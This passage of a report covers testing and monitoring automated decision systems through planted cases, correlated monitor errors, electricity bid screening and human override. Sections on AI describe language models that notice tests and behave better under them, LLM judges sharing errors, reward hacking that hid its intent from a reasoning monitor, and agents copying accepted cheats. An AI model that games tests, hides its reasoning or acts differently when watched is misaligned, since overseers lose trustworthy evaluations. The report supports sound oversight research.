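| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A monitor with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching the 29 cases in a row needed to pass, so an operator that expects an occasional miss should plan for a larger test. The operator must also fix the number of planted cases in advance, because even a mediocre monitor will eventually catch 29 in a row if the operator keeps planting cases until it does.

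Showing that a monitor works poorly takes far fewer planted cases than showing that it works well. If a monitor misses all of the first five planted cases, its detection rate is almost certainly below 50%, since a monitor that caught half would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time.

### Choosing the faults

These numbers assume that all the planted cases are about equally hard to catch. In practice, detection depends on the size of the lie. In this invented test, a welfare office plants 120 applications that understate income by different amounts:

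| Income understated by | Planted | Caught | Share of real false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 4 (10%) | 70% |
| 20% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 20% |
| 50% | 40 | 38 (95%) | 10% |

The office caught 64 of the 120 planted cases, or 53%. But most real lies are small, and weighting each size of lie by how common it is lowers the detection rate to 27.5%. The office needs random audits to learn how common each size is, so planted cases can't replace those audits.

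The fault GAO chose, a Social Security number that was never issued, should be easy to catch by checking the government's own records. A monitor that misses it will probably miss harder faults too. Catching it would have been much less informative, because the monitor could still miss a stolen number, which belongs to a real person and may match the records perfectly.

Operators can choose faults in three main ways, which answer different questions.

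| Source of the fault | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to ordinary cases | Whether the monitor is working at all, and how it handles accidental errors | Cheats don't choose their lies at random |
| Copies of past fraud | Whether the monitor still catches known schemes | The files contain only fraud that somebody caught |
| A tester who adapts to the monitor | How much effort it takes to get through | The result depends on the tester's skill and knowledge |

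Planted cases copied from past fraud tend to overstate how well a monitor works. If the monitor caught most of the fraud on file, it should catch the copies too, even if it misses other kinds of fraud. An operator can reduce this bias by copying cases that were discovered in other ways, such as through a random audit or a tip from a neighbour.

An adaptive tester adjusts each attempt to how the monitor responded to the last one. A rule might flag any bank account that receives benefits for more than four households. A copy of last year's fraud, in which 12 households shared an account, will trigger this rule every time. The adaptive tester submits the same 12 and is refused, tries six and is refused again, then tries three and is paid. The monitor caught two of her three attempts, but a detection rate of 67% would be very misleading, because she can now collect for all 12 households by opening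 four accounts. The operator should instead record that she got through on the third attempt, with no information except the refusal letters.

Real participants adapt in the same way. In 2024 CMS began requiring a three-way call between the broker, the consumer and the call centre for certain changes. CMS officials and five of the organisations GAO interviewed said people had since posed as the consumer on these calls. The call centre asks for details such as name, address and date of birth, which an impostor can often find online.

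GAO's testers tried to act like ordinary consumers, so they were not adaptive in this sense. Someone who studied the controls and changed tactics after each refusal might have done even better.

The tester should have the same information and number of attempts as a real participant. If she can read the monitor's code, the test measures security against an insider. When she gets a case past the monitor, the operator should close the gap, add the case to its regular tests and let her try again, because a fix that catches only her last trick may be easy to avoid.

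### Keeping the test secret and cleaning up

Staff who know a test is under way will read files more carefully. The operator should leave the list of planted cases with a few people outside the department being tested, and spread the cases over ordinary weeks. The list should record each case's fault and the expected response before the case goes in, so that nobody can later decide a missed fault didn't count.

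The cases also have to look ordinary. GAO expected its fictitious applicants to fail the website's identity questions because they had no credit history, whereas a criminal using a stolen identity might have passed. Other giveaways include consecutive case numbers, a new email address for every applicant, or a batch of applications from the same office computer.

A planted case that succeeds can take something from a real person. If five fictitious children win places at a school, five real children lose theirs. The operator can avoid this by withdrawing the planted applicants just before it runs the final allocation, though any later safeguards will then go untested. The operator should never put a fictitious patient on a live list for donor organs, where even a short delay could make someone miss a transplant. A copy of the system is enough for testing the software, but it won't show what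 staff would do under pressure.

Afterwards, the operator has to remove the planted cases from everything that learns from the log. If they stay in the training data with the label "fraud", the next version of the monitor may learn to recognise the test team's habits. They would also distort the baseline and the counts of real fraud. The operator should keep them in the log, with a later entry that marks them as planted.

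Lying on an application for public money is normally a crime. GAO's investigators worked for congressional committees and followed standards for official investigations, but a journalist or academic who copied their method could face prosecution. An operator needs written authority for the test, a limit on the money at stake and someone who can halt it. Invented identities are safer than real ones, because using a Social Security number that nobody holds can't create a false record for a stranger.

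The test also deceives people who have done nothing wrong. A broker may spend an unpaid hour helping someone who doesn't exist, and a clerk may fear for her job after missing a fake. It seems fairest to use the results to fix the process rather than to discipline individuals, especially since one clerk will rarely see enough planted cases to measure her performance. Publishing a detailed account of how a fake got through will also help real cheats. The operator can reduce that risk by closing the gap before publishing.

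### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have routinely used planted cases for more than two decades. A screener at an X-ray machine may never see a real bomb in her career, so her record of real detections gives almost no information about how well she would spot one. To test her, threat image projection software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, or displays a stored picture of a whole bag with a weapon inside.

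The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message that the image was artificial and records a hit. If she lets the bag pass, a message shows that she missed a threat. If one bag in 50 contains a projected threat and she checks 300 bags in a shift, she will see six, so she needs five shifts to reach 29. The passenger loses at most a few seconds, and clearing the screen removes the planted case.

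Projecting threats may improve screeners' performance, because it makes threats more common and people tend to miss a larger share of the objects they are searching for when those objects are rare. This is a benefit as long as the airport keeps the software on, but the measured rate wouldn't apply to a checkpoint that had switched it off.

Screeners can also learn to spot the test images. If the library is small, they will start to recognise particular guns, and a badly inserted image may have edges or shading that no real object would have. An airport has to renew the library and include new kinds of weapon. Even then, the score measures only how well the screener reads the screen. To test whether the X-ray machine would show a real explosive clearly, or whether a colleague would find it when she opened the bag, someone has to carry a physical imitation through the checkpoint.

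### Unimagined faults and recognised tests

Planted cases test only for faults that somebody has thought of. GAO used fictitious applicants to test whether the Marketplace accepts people who don't exist, which could not show how often brokers change real people's plans. GAO found that problem by searching the enrolment data, where it counted at least 160,000 applications in 2024 on which at least three brokers had acted for the same start date. CMS last assessed the subsidy's fraud risk in 2018 and, according to Reason (2025), has promised a new assessment. A test plan based on the 2018 assessment would probably have missed schemes that appeared later.

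A second limit is that the person or system being tested may recognise the test. For example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were undergoing a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

AI models can create a similar problem without anyone programming them to. In safety tests, developers and outside researchers have found that recent language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and that they often behave better when they do. Other differences between the scenarios could explain this, but in some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers weakened the internal signals that go with such suspicion. The effect varies between models and tests. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, so a transcript that mentions no suspicion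 doesn't prove that the model took the scenario as real.

This matters to an operator when a language model reviews applications or software agents submit bids. A reviewing model might examine a planted case closely because it looks invented, then let through an actual false claim that looks routine. Several monitors built on the same model might all recognise the same test.

To check how easily its planted cases can be recognised, the operator could show reviewers, human or automated, 40 files, half of them planted, and ask which are fake. A reviewer who guessed would get about 20 right, and would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. Planted cases that copy a real file and change one detail should be harder to spot than those written from scratch, provided the operator removes anything that identifies the original applicant.

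Random audits provide an even better check on the planted cases, because they find false claims that nobody planted. If the monitor catches 95% of planted false claims but had flagged only 60% of the similar ones that auditors found, the planted cases are either too easy to catch or too easy to recognise as planted. The operator should then rely on the 60% figure until it has made better test cases.

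## When automated monitors share the faults of what they watch

People can examine only a small share of the cases in a busy automated allocation system. Many operators therefore use monitoring software, which can check far more. According to ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026), the software that looks for overpriced offers in the region's electricity market covered 1.9 million asset hours in 2025 (an asset hour is one generator running for one hour). It acts before the market sets its price, faster than any person could intervene, and applies the same rules to every offer.

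The main weakness of an automated monitor is that it may fail on the same cases as the system it watches. Both may use the same data, as when an auditor in Georgia checks a benefit denial against the wage database that caused the error. They may also share an assumption. For example, a monitor that took its expected results from the faulty lung simulation would have repeated its mistake about blood types. If one language model scores applications and a copy of it reviews the scores, both may misread the same unusual payslip.

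### How much a second check adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

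| Correlation between misses | Faults that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor catches fewer than half of the faults that the first one misses. An operator that assumed the two monitors were independent would expect it to catch 90% of them.

The operator can reduce the share of faults that both monitors miss by making the monitors less alike or more accurate. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce that share from 5.5% to 4.6%. Halving the second monitor's miss rate would reduce it to 3.8% if the correlation stayed at 0.5. A less similar monitor is therefore a poor choice if it is also much less accurate.

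With three or more monitors, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many faults get past all of them. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of faults and every pair misses 1% together, so every correlation is zero. If the three are fully independent, 0.1% of faults get past all of them. But every pair could be missing the same 1%, in which case the third monitor catches nothing that the first two missed.

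*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a gap of this kind among 67 language models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate the measured figure.

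### Shared mistakes in language models

Operators often use one language model to check another because models can read free text, such as an applicant's letter, that simpler software can't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested how reliable such checks are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using nine models to judge answers from 39 models. Every model answered 8,707 hard questions both with and without multiple-choice options. The researchers marked the multiple-choice answers against a key to measure how accurate each model was and how much its mistakes resembled each judge's. The judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the key.

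Judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from another company's larger model, even though the small model had got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the larger one 51%.

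Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They caution that their results are correlations and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models answering about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. An operator that investigates only when two models disagree would miss these shared wrong answers.

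They also simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would leave out only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on the next firm's model to correct the mistake.

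Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

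At that correlation, even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine judges together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different test with fixed answers.

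### Choosing a different model

A common remedy is to take the monitor from a different company than the system. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models by training simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal signals, whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

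Other studies disagree about how similar particular models' errors are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were almost unrelated across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, although most of the other models had correlations of about 0.90 with each other. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasts on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The tasks and model versions differ, so an operator can't rely on a published figure and should measure the overlap in errors on its own cases.

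Planting known faults is a good way to check whether two monitors miss the same ones. With 200 planted faults and two monitors that each miss 10%, about 2 faults would get past both monitors if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An operator could ask two models whether a household's income is above the limit and, separately, whether it is at or below the limit. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. In the researchers' tests on written answers, this check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors. It missed those where the models were wrong but consistent, as they would be if both said a poor household was above the limit and denied that it was at or below it. Training models not to contradict themselves will make the check less useful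 without necessarily reducing their errors.

### Capping bids in electricity markets

Some of the longest-running automated monitors are in American electricity markets, where software both chooses which generators run and screens their offers. Generators at the same place on the grid receive the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. When supply is tight, a firm that the market can't do without could raise this price by asking for more.

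Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets*, explain the screening in New England and New York:

1. A structural test looks for conditions that let a firm raise prices. New England's software checks whether the market could meet demand without that firm, while New York's looks for congested power lines.
2. A conduct test compares the firm's offer with a reference level, which estimates what the generator would ask under competition. The estimate usually comes from its past accepted offers, its costs or past market prices.
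3. If the offer exceeds the reference level by more than a set margin, an impact test works out how much it would raise the market price. If the effect is large, the software replaces the offer with the reference level.

The margins are generous. Outside congested areas, NYISO, the New York grid operator, sets the limit at 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) above a generator's reference level, whichever is lower. For a generator with a reference level of $40, a 300% increase would be $120, so the $100 margin applies and the limit is $140.

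Suppose this generator offers power at $170. The offer fails the conduct test, and the software calculates that the market price would be $170 with this offer but $45 with the reference level. Because the difference is so large, the software lowers the offer to $40, and the generator receives the market price of $45. An offer of $139, just below the limit, would have passed the conduct test and might have earned the generator $139, even though it is more than three times the reference level.

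Fusar Bassini and colleagues used data from 2018 and 2019 to see whether firms adapt. They compared bids in hours when conditions were just tight enough to start the screening with bids in hours when conditions fell just short. Between 30% and 40% of the bidders they analysed lowered their highest bids when the screening was on, typically by $4–5 per MWh in New England and $9–10 in New York. They detected no effect on either market as a whole, and conclude that the limits are probably too loose. Some firms may also have had no intention of overcharging.

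The weak point is the reference level, the monitor's measure of normal bidding, because it is often based on the bidder's own behaviour. *An Experimental Test of Automatic Mitigation of Wholesale Electricity Prices* (Shawhan, 2013) examined a procedure of this kind. Knowledge Problem's *An Experimental Test of Automated Market Power Mitigation Finds the Procedures Work* explains that the procedure kept prices down as long as suppliers had no market power when the lines were uncongested. Suppliers that had market power at those times could use it to push up their reference levels. A generator that raised its reference level from $40 to $60 would raise its limit from $140 to $160.

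### What the market monitors report

In New England, about 132,000 asset hours (7% of the total) failed a structural test in 2025, but the software changed offers in only 399 (0.02%). The region's market monitor, a team of economists, engineers and other analysts, considers the market competitive. It estimates that offers above cost raised real-time prices by 5.9%.

More than half of the 399 interventions concerned generators that the grid operator had manually told to run. The margin for these generators is only 10%, and the software changed their offers in 210 of 1,106 asset hours. They may have more opportunity to overcharge, but the contrast suggests the software would intervene more often elsewhere if the margins were tighter. The monitor recommends reviewing the thresholds and basing reference levels more on costs. In New York, Potomac Economics (2025), the market's outside monitor,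 says tighter thresholds may be justified in some areas outside New York City.

The monitors' estimates can also share faults with the market. The New England monitor estimates how much offers above cost raise day-ahead prices by using a simulator that copies the logic of the market software. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the offers, but an error in that logic would affect both the market and the simulation, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

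### Optimising against the monitor's score

A monitor becomes less reliable when participants can use its verdicts to choose what to submit. Suppose it catches 90% of false claims, but a claims agent can test 20 versions of a lie against it before submitting one. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

An operator can cause the same problem by accident. Suppose a welfare office is choosing between two versions of its model. Version A wrongly refuses 100 families, and the monitor flags 90 of them. Version B wrongly refuses 150. The monitor can't assess 100 of these because they are paid in cash, and it flags 45 of the other 50. If the office picks the version with fewer alarms, it will choose B.

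*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that when an AI model cheats successfully during training, the training reinforces the cheating. Training can repeat this selection thousands of times. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues with a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

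An operator should keep at least one test that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. It should also draw a new random sample of cases each time it runs that test, because a sample that has already influenced a choice is no longer independent of the result.

### Cheating among AI agents

When the participants are software agents that can read each other's work, they can also learn from what the monitor accepts. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

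| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat with an AI reviewer's verdict, nearly always a rejection | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so the differences between rows are only approximate. The last row is the most worrying for an operator. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In another experiment, most agents copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected in the record.

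Vaid offers two explanations. Agents cheated more when they saw a label of "accepted", perhaps because it acted as permission. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, even if the recorded cheat was rejected.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it said the cheat had been accepted.

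The reviewer caught the cheating even though it was the same model as the agents, so a model can sometimes detect faults in copies of itself. It may have succeeded because the rule was explicit and the cheating was visible in the code. A copy of the same model could find it much harder to notice a subtle error of judgement, such as underrating a certain kind of applicant.

Results also varied widely between models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not carry over to agents that bid for computing time.

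A Google DeepMind simulation produced similar behaviour, although nobody had planted a cheat in it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent found a gap in the automated grader for a shared set of mathematics problems. The platform added every accepted proof to a common library, where other agents found and copied the method. Import AI (2026) notes that the agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

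An operator whose participants are software agents should keep rejected attempts in its own log but probably leave them out of any record the participants share. Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. Delaying acceptance until a submission has passed a hidden check would also help, as would having someone read the agents' reports.

### What ends the chain of monitors

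An operator could add a second monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second, but each one helps only with faults it doesn't share with the others. The operator can look for shared faults by using different methods, separate data or random audits by people.

Using different methods is usually the cheapest way to avoid shared faults. In Colombia, for example, the search for repeated answers caught false scores that a density test would have missed. Two methods that look for different signs of a fault are likely to catch more than two language models doing the same task. But both methods can still fail if they read the same falsified record.

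Separate data can reveal a false record, as when an investigator checks reported wages against payslips or a market monitor bases reference levels on fuel costs instead of past bids. Using separate data costs more, and the new source may have its own errors. It also won't reveal a fault in the rule. If the definition of a household wrongly excludes foster children, even perfect records from two agencies will lead to the same wrong refusal.

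Of the three, only random audits can show how often all the monitors miss the same fault, but such shared misses may be too rare for an affordable sample to measure. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 cases have a fault and two monitors each miss 10% of them. Both monitors would miss about 20 faults if their misses were independent, or 110 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. An operator that audited 1,000 of the roughly 98,000 unflagged cases would expect to find 0.2 faults if the misses were independent and 1.1 if they were correlated, which is too few to tell the two situations apart. Planted cases measure the overlap better for known faults.

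Language models can reduce the human work, but perhaps not by much. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of true answers needed by more than half. With such a judge, an operator that needed 1,825 audits to measure an error rate would still need more than 900.

People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this was still better than the nine models. Auditors should therefore decide each case before seeing the software's decision, and a second auditor should repeat some cases without knowing the first auditor's result.

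It also matters whom the human monitors report to. ISO New England says its internal monitor works independently of management and reports to a committee of the board. New York's outside monitor reports directly to the grid operator's board, according to Potomac Economics' *New York ISO*. Both monitors have used that position to question the thresholds. The screening software could not have done so, because it uses those thresholds to identify problem offers.

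## What human override can and cannot correct

An override is a human decision that replaces or stops the system's decision. It can correct a harmful case only if the case reaches someone with the time to examine it and the authority to change the result, and even independent human monitors have limited time.

### One day of decisions

Suppose a national benefits system makes 100,000 decisions a day, of which 500 are harmful. Its monitor flags 80% of the harmful decisions, or 400, and reviewers never see the other 100. It also wrongly flags 1.6% of the 99,500 harmless decisions, or 1,592. Reviewers therefore receive 1,992 cases a day, of which about one in five is harmful. At ten minutes each, these cases take 332 hours, enough to occupy 42 people for a full eight-hour day without breaks.

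If the office can afford only 21 reviewers, they have five minutes per case. If it instead makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it catches 90% of harmful decisions but also falsely flags 5% of the rest, the office needs about 113 reviewers, up from 42. The extra 71 reviewers would see 50 more harmful decisions a day.

The result also depends on how well the reviewers judge.

| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
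|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions reversed, of 400 | 320 (80%) | 200 (50%) |
| Sound decisions wrongly reversed, of 1,592 | 80 (5%) | 159 (10%) |
| Harmful decisions left at the end of the day | 260 | 459 |

The hurried reviewers barely improve on the original 500, because most of the cases they see were already right. Neither team can help the 100 people whose cases the monitor missed. Those people have to notice the mistake and appeal.

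### How often people override

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined how much help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time, worried about what their supervisors would think, and tended to regard the computer's answer as objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the system's legal basis.

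Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to score how likely a woman who reports violence by a partner is to be attacked again. The score helps determine how much protection she gets. An audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's score in about 95% of cases. They can raise a score but not lower it, so an override can give a woman more protection but can't free up protection for someone who needs it more.

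Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defer much less to their tool. They use its risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and they disagreed with it about a third of the time. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9%, but would have been 20% if staff had followed the score alone. An earlier study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault.

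This is probably because the Allegheny staff had information the software lacked, including what the caller had just told them. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing.

A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. In the example above, only 0.5% of all decisions are harmful, so perfect reviewers who saw every case would override about as rarely as the Polish clerks did. The rate can also miss overrides, because a clerk who wants a different profile might record an answer differently, leaving no disagreement in the log. An operator needs to know what shares of wrong and right decisions its reviewers reverse, and it can measure both with planted cases and blind second reviews.

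### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong recommendation, or fail to look for a problem because the software didn't flag one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) describes how fraud examiners rely too heavily on risk scores and gravitate towards familiar kinds of fraud. Ugale regards these habits as predictable results of working under pressure, and wants agencies to test how examiners use a tool as well as whether its scores are accurate.

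A 2025 experiment suggests that biased advice can strongly influence human decisions. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Professional recruiters might resist more, since the participants weren't recruiters and had nothing at stake.

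Qazi and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. One group received language-model advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases, while the other received correct advice. Diagnostic accuracy was about 73% in the first group, compared with 85% in the second. The trial had only 44 doctors, but it gives little reason to think that a warning or a short course is enough to prevent such mistakes.

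People who rely on software can also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Still, an operator that expects staff to take over when the software fails should have them decide some cases unaided, and should check those decisions.

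Reviewers can also record a provisional decision before they see the software's. This gives them a reason to examine the file, but slows each review. At 15 minutes a case, the benefits office would need 63 reviewers instead of 42.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known argument against using human oversight as a safeguard. Green examined 41 policies and argued, citing evidence, that most of them rely on people to do something they can't do reliably. The promise of oversight also makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the clerk who makes the final decision, then blame the clerk when something goes wrong.

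Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to present evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the system starts.

The evidence on human override is arguably mixed. The Allegheny staff caught errors and reduced a racial gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to do better together when the people were better at the task than the AI. These findings support choosing carefully where to put reviewers more than removing them.

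A second reply is that people are entitled to a hearing from someone who can understand their circumstances, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to offer appeals, but it doesn't make oversight an effective check on errors. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent or biased and suggests designing institutions on that assumption, for example with limited terms and collective decisions.

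Green's demand for evidence is still justified despite these replies. Testing reviewers with a few dozen planted cases costs little compared with employing 42 of them, and an agency that hasn't run such a test has no good basis for calling its reviewers a safeguard.

### When harm outruns a person

Even excellent reviewers cannot prevent damage that happens before they see a case. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used software to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the stock market. The software set its pace by how much others were trading, regardless of price. When high-speed trading firms began passing the contracts among themselves, trading volume rose and the software sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded over 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

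The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, too short a time for a committee to meet. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. People at the exchanges later corrected some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because both sides of a trade can return what they received, which is rarely possible with a school year or a donor organ.

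On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Technicians had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions activated an old program that kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

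Knight had people watching, and they tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old program on those servers too. The staff had misunderstood the cause and had no tested procedure for stopping everything, while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute.

### Halts, delays and fallback rules

An operator has three main ways to limit harm that happens too quickly for people to prevent. Suppose a faulty update makes 10% of the benefits system's decisions wrong, and staff need three hours to notice. If decisions arrive evenly, the system makes 12,500 in that time, and 1,250 are wrong.

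| Measure | Wrong decisions that take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and stop the system | 1,250 | None until something fails |
| Automatic halt after 500 decisions | 50 | False alarms stop a working system |
| Hold every refusal for 24 hours | None, if all the wrong decisions are refusals | Everyone refused waits an extra day for an answer |
| Switch to a simple fallback rule after 500 decisions | 50, plus the fallback's own errors | The fallback is usually less accurate |

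A badly designed halt can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in the first four trading days, and many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the rule within a week. On one day in August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

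Delays suit decisions that are hard to reverse but not urgent, such as ending someone's benefit. A fallback rule suits goods that people need continuously. For example, an office could keep paying last month's amount until it had repaired the software, although this wouldn't help new applicants. The operator should test the fallback regularly and make sure participants can't profit from triggering it, because fraudsters have a reason to cause a halt if it always leads to payment without checks.

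### When people bypass the list

A donor organ won't stay usable through a long halt, and procurement organizations argue that it often won't last long enough for them to work through the ranked list either. GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026) explains that the first transplant program to receive an offer generally has an hour to respond, and the next has 30 minutes. If ten programs in a row used all their time and then refused, the organ would deteriorate for more than five hours.

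Staff can bypass patients on the transplant list and offer an organ to a hospital they expect to accept it. Transplant professionals call this allocation out of sequence and once reserved it for unusual cases, such as a problem discovered during surgery. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, procurement organizations skipped patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier. There were 41,119 such transplants that year, so this happened in about 7,800 of them.

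A 2025 New York Times investigation into skipping patients on transplant waiting lists, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), described a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below the patient at the top. Some recipients were less sick than the patients they overtook, and some were not on the list at all. Online Journalism Awards' *Chaos in America’s Organ Transplant System* cites the newspaper's finding that more than 1,200 people died after coming near the top of a list and being passed over. Some of them might have died anyway or been unable to use the organ, so this isn't a count of deaths caused by skipping.

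### Differences between organizations

Organ procurement organizations differ widely in how often their staff bypass the list. If staff did so only when an organ was hard to place, we would expect organizations with similar donors to do it about equally often. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that the share of livers allocated out of sequence rose from 5% to 18% over those years, and ranged from 2% to 39% across organizations. For kidneys in 2022 and 2023, Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, found a range from 0% to 43%.

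Differences in donors, distance or nearby hospitals could explain some of the variation. But such a wide range suggests that local habits matter a lot, and that a patient's chance of keeping her place depends partly on which organization recovers the organ.

In Yu's interview *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026), transplant surgeon Joel Adler says workarounds are almost inevitable when competing pressures don't match the system's goals. Regulators now judge procurement organizations partly by how many of the organs they procure reach a patient. An organization can improve its figures by skipping the list, and those figures don't count the patients it skips.

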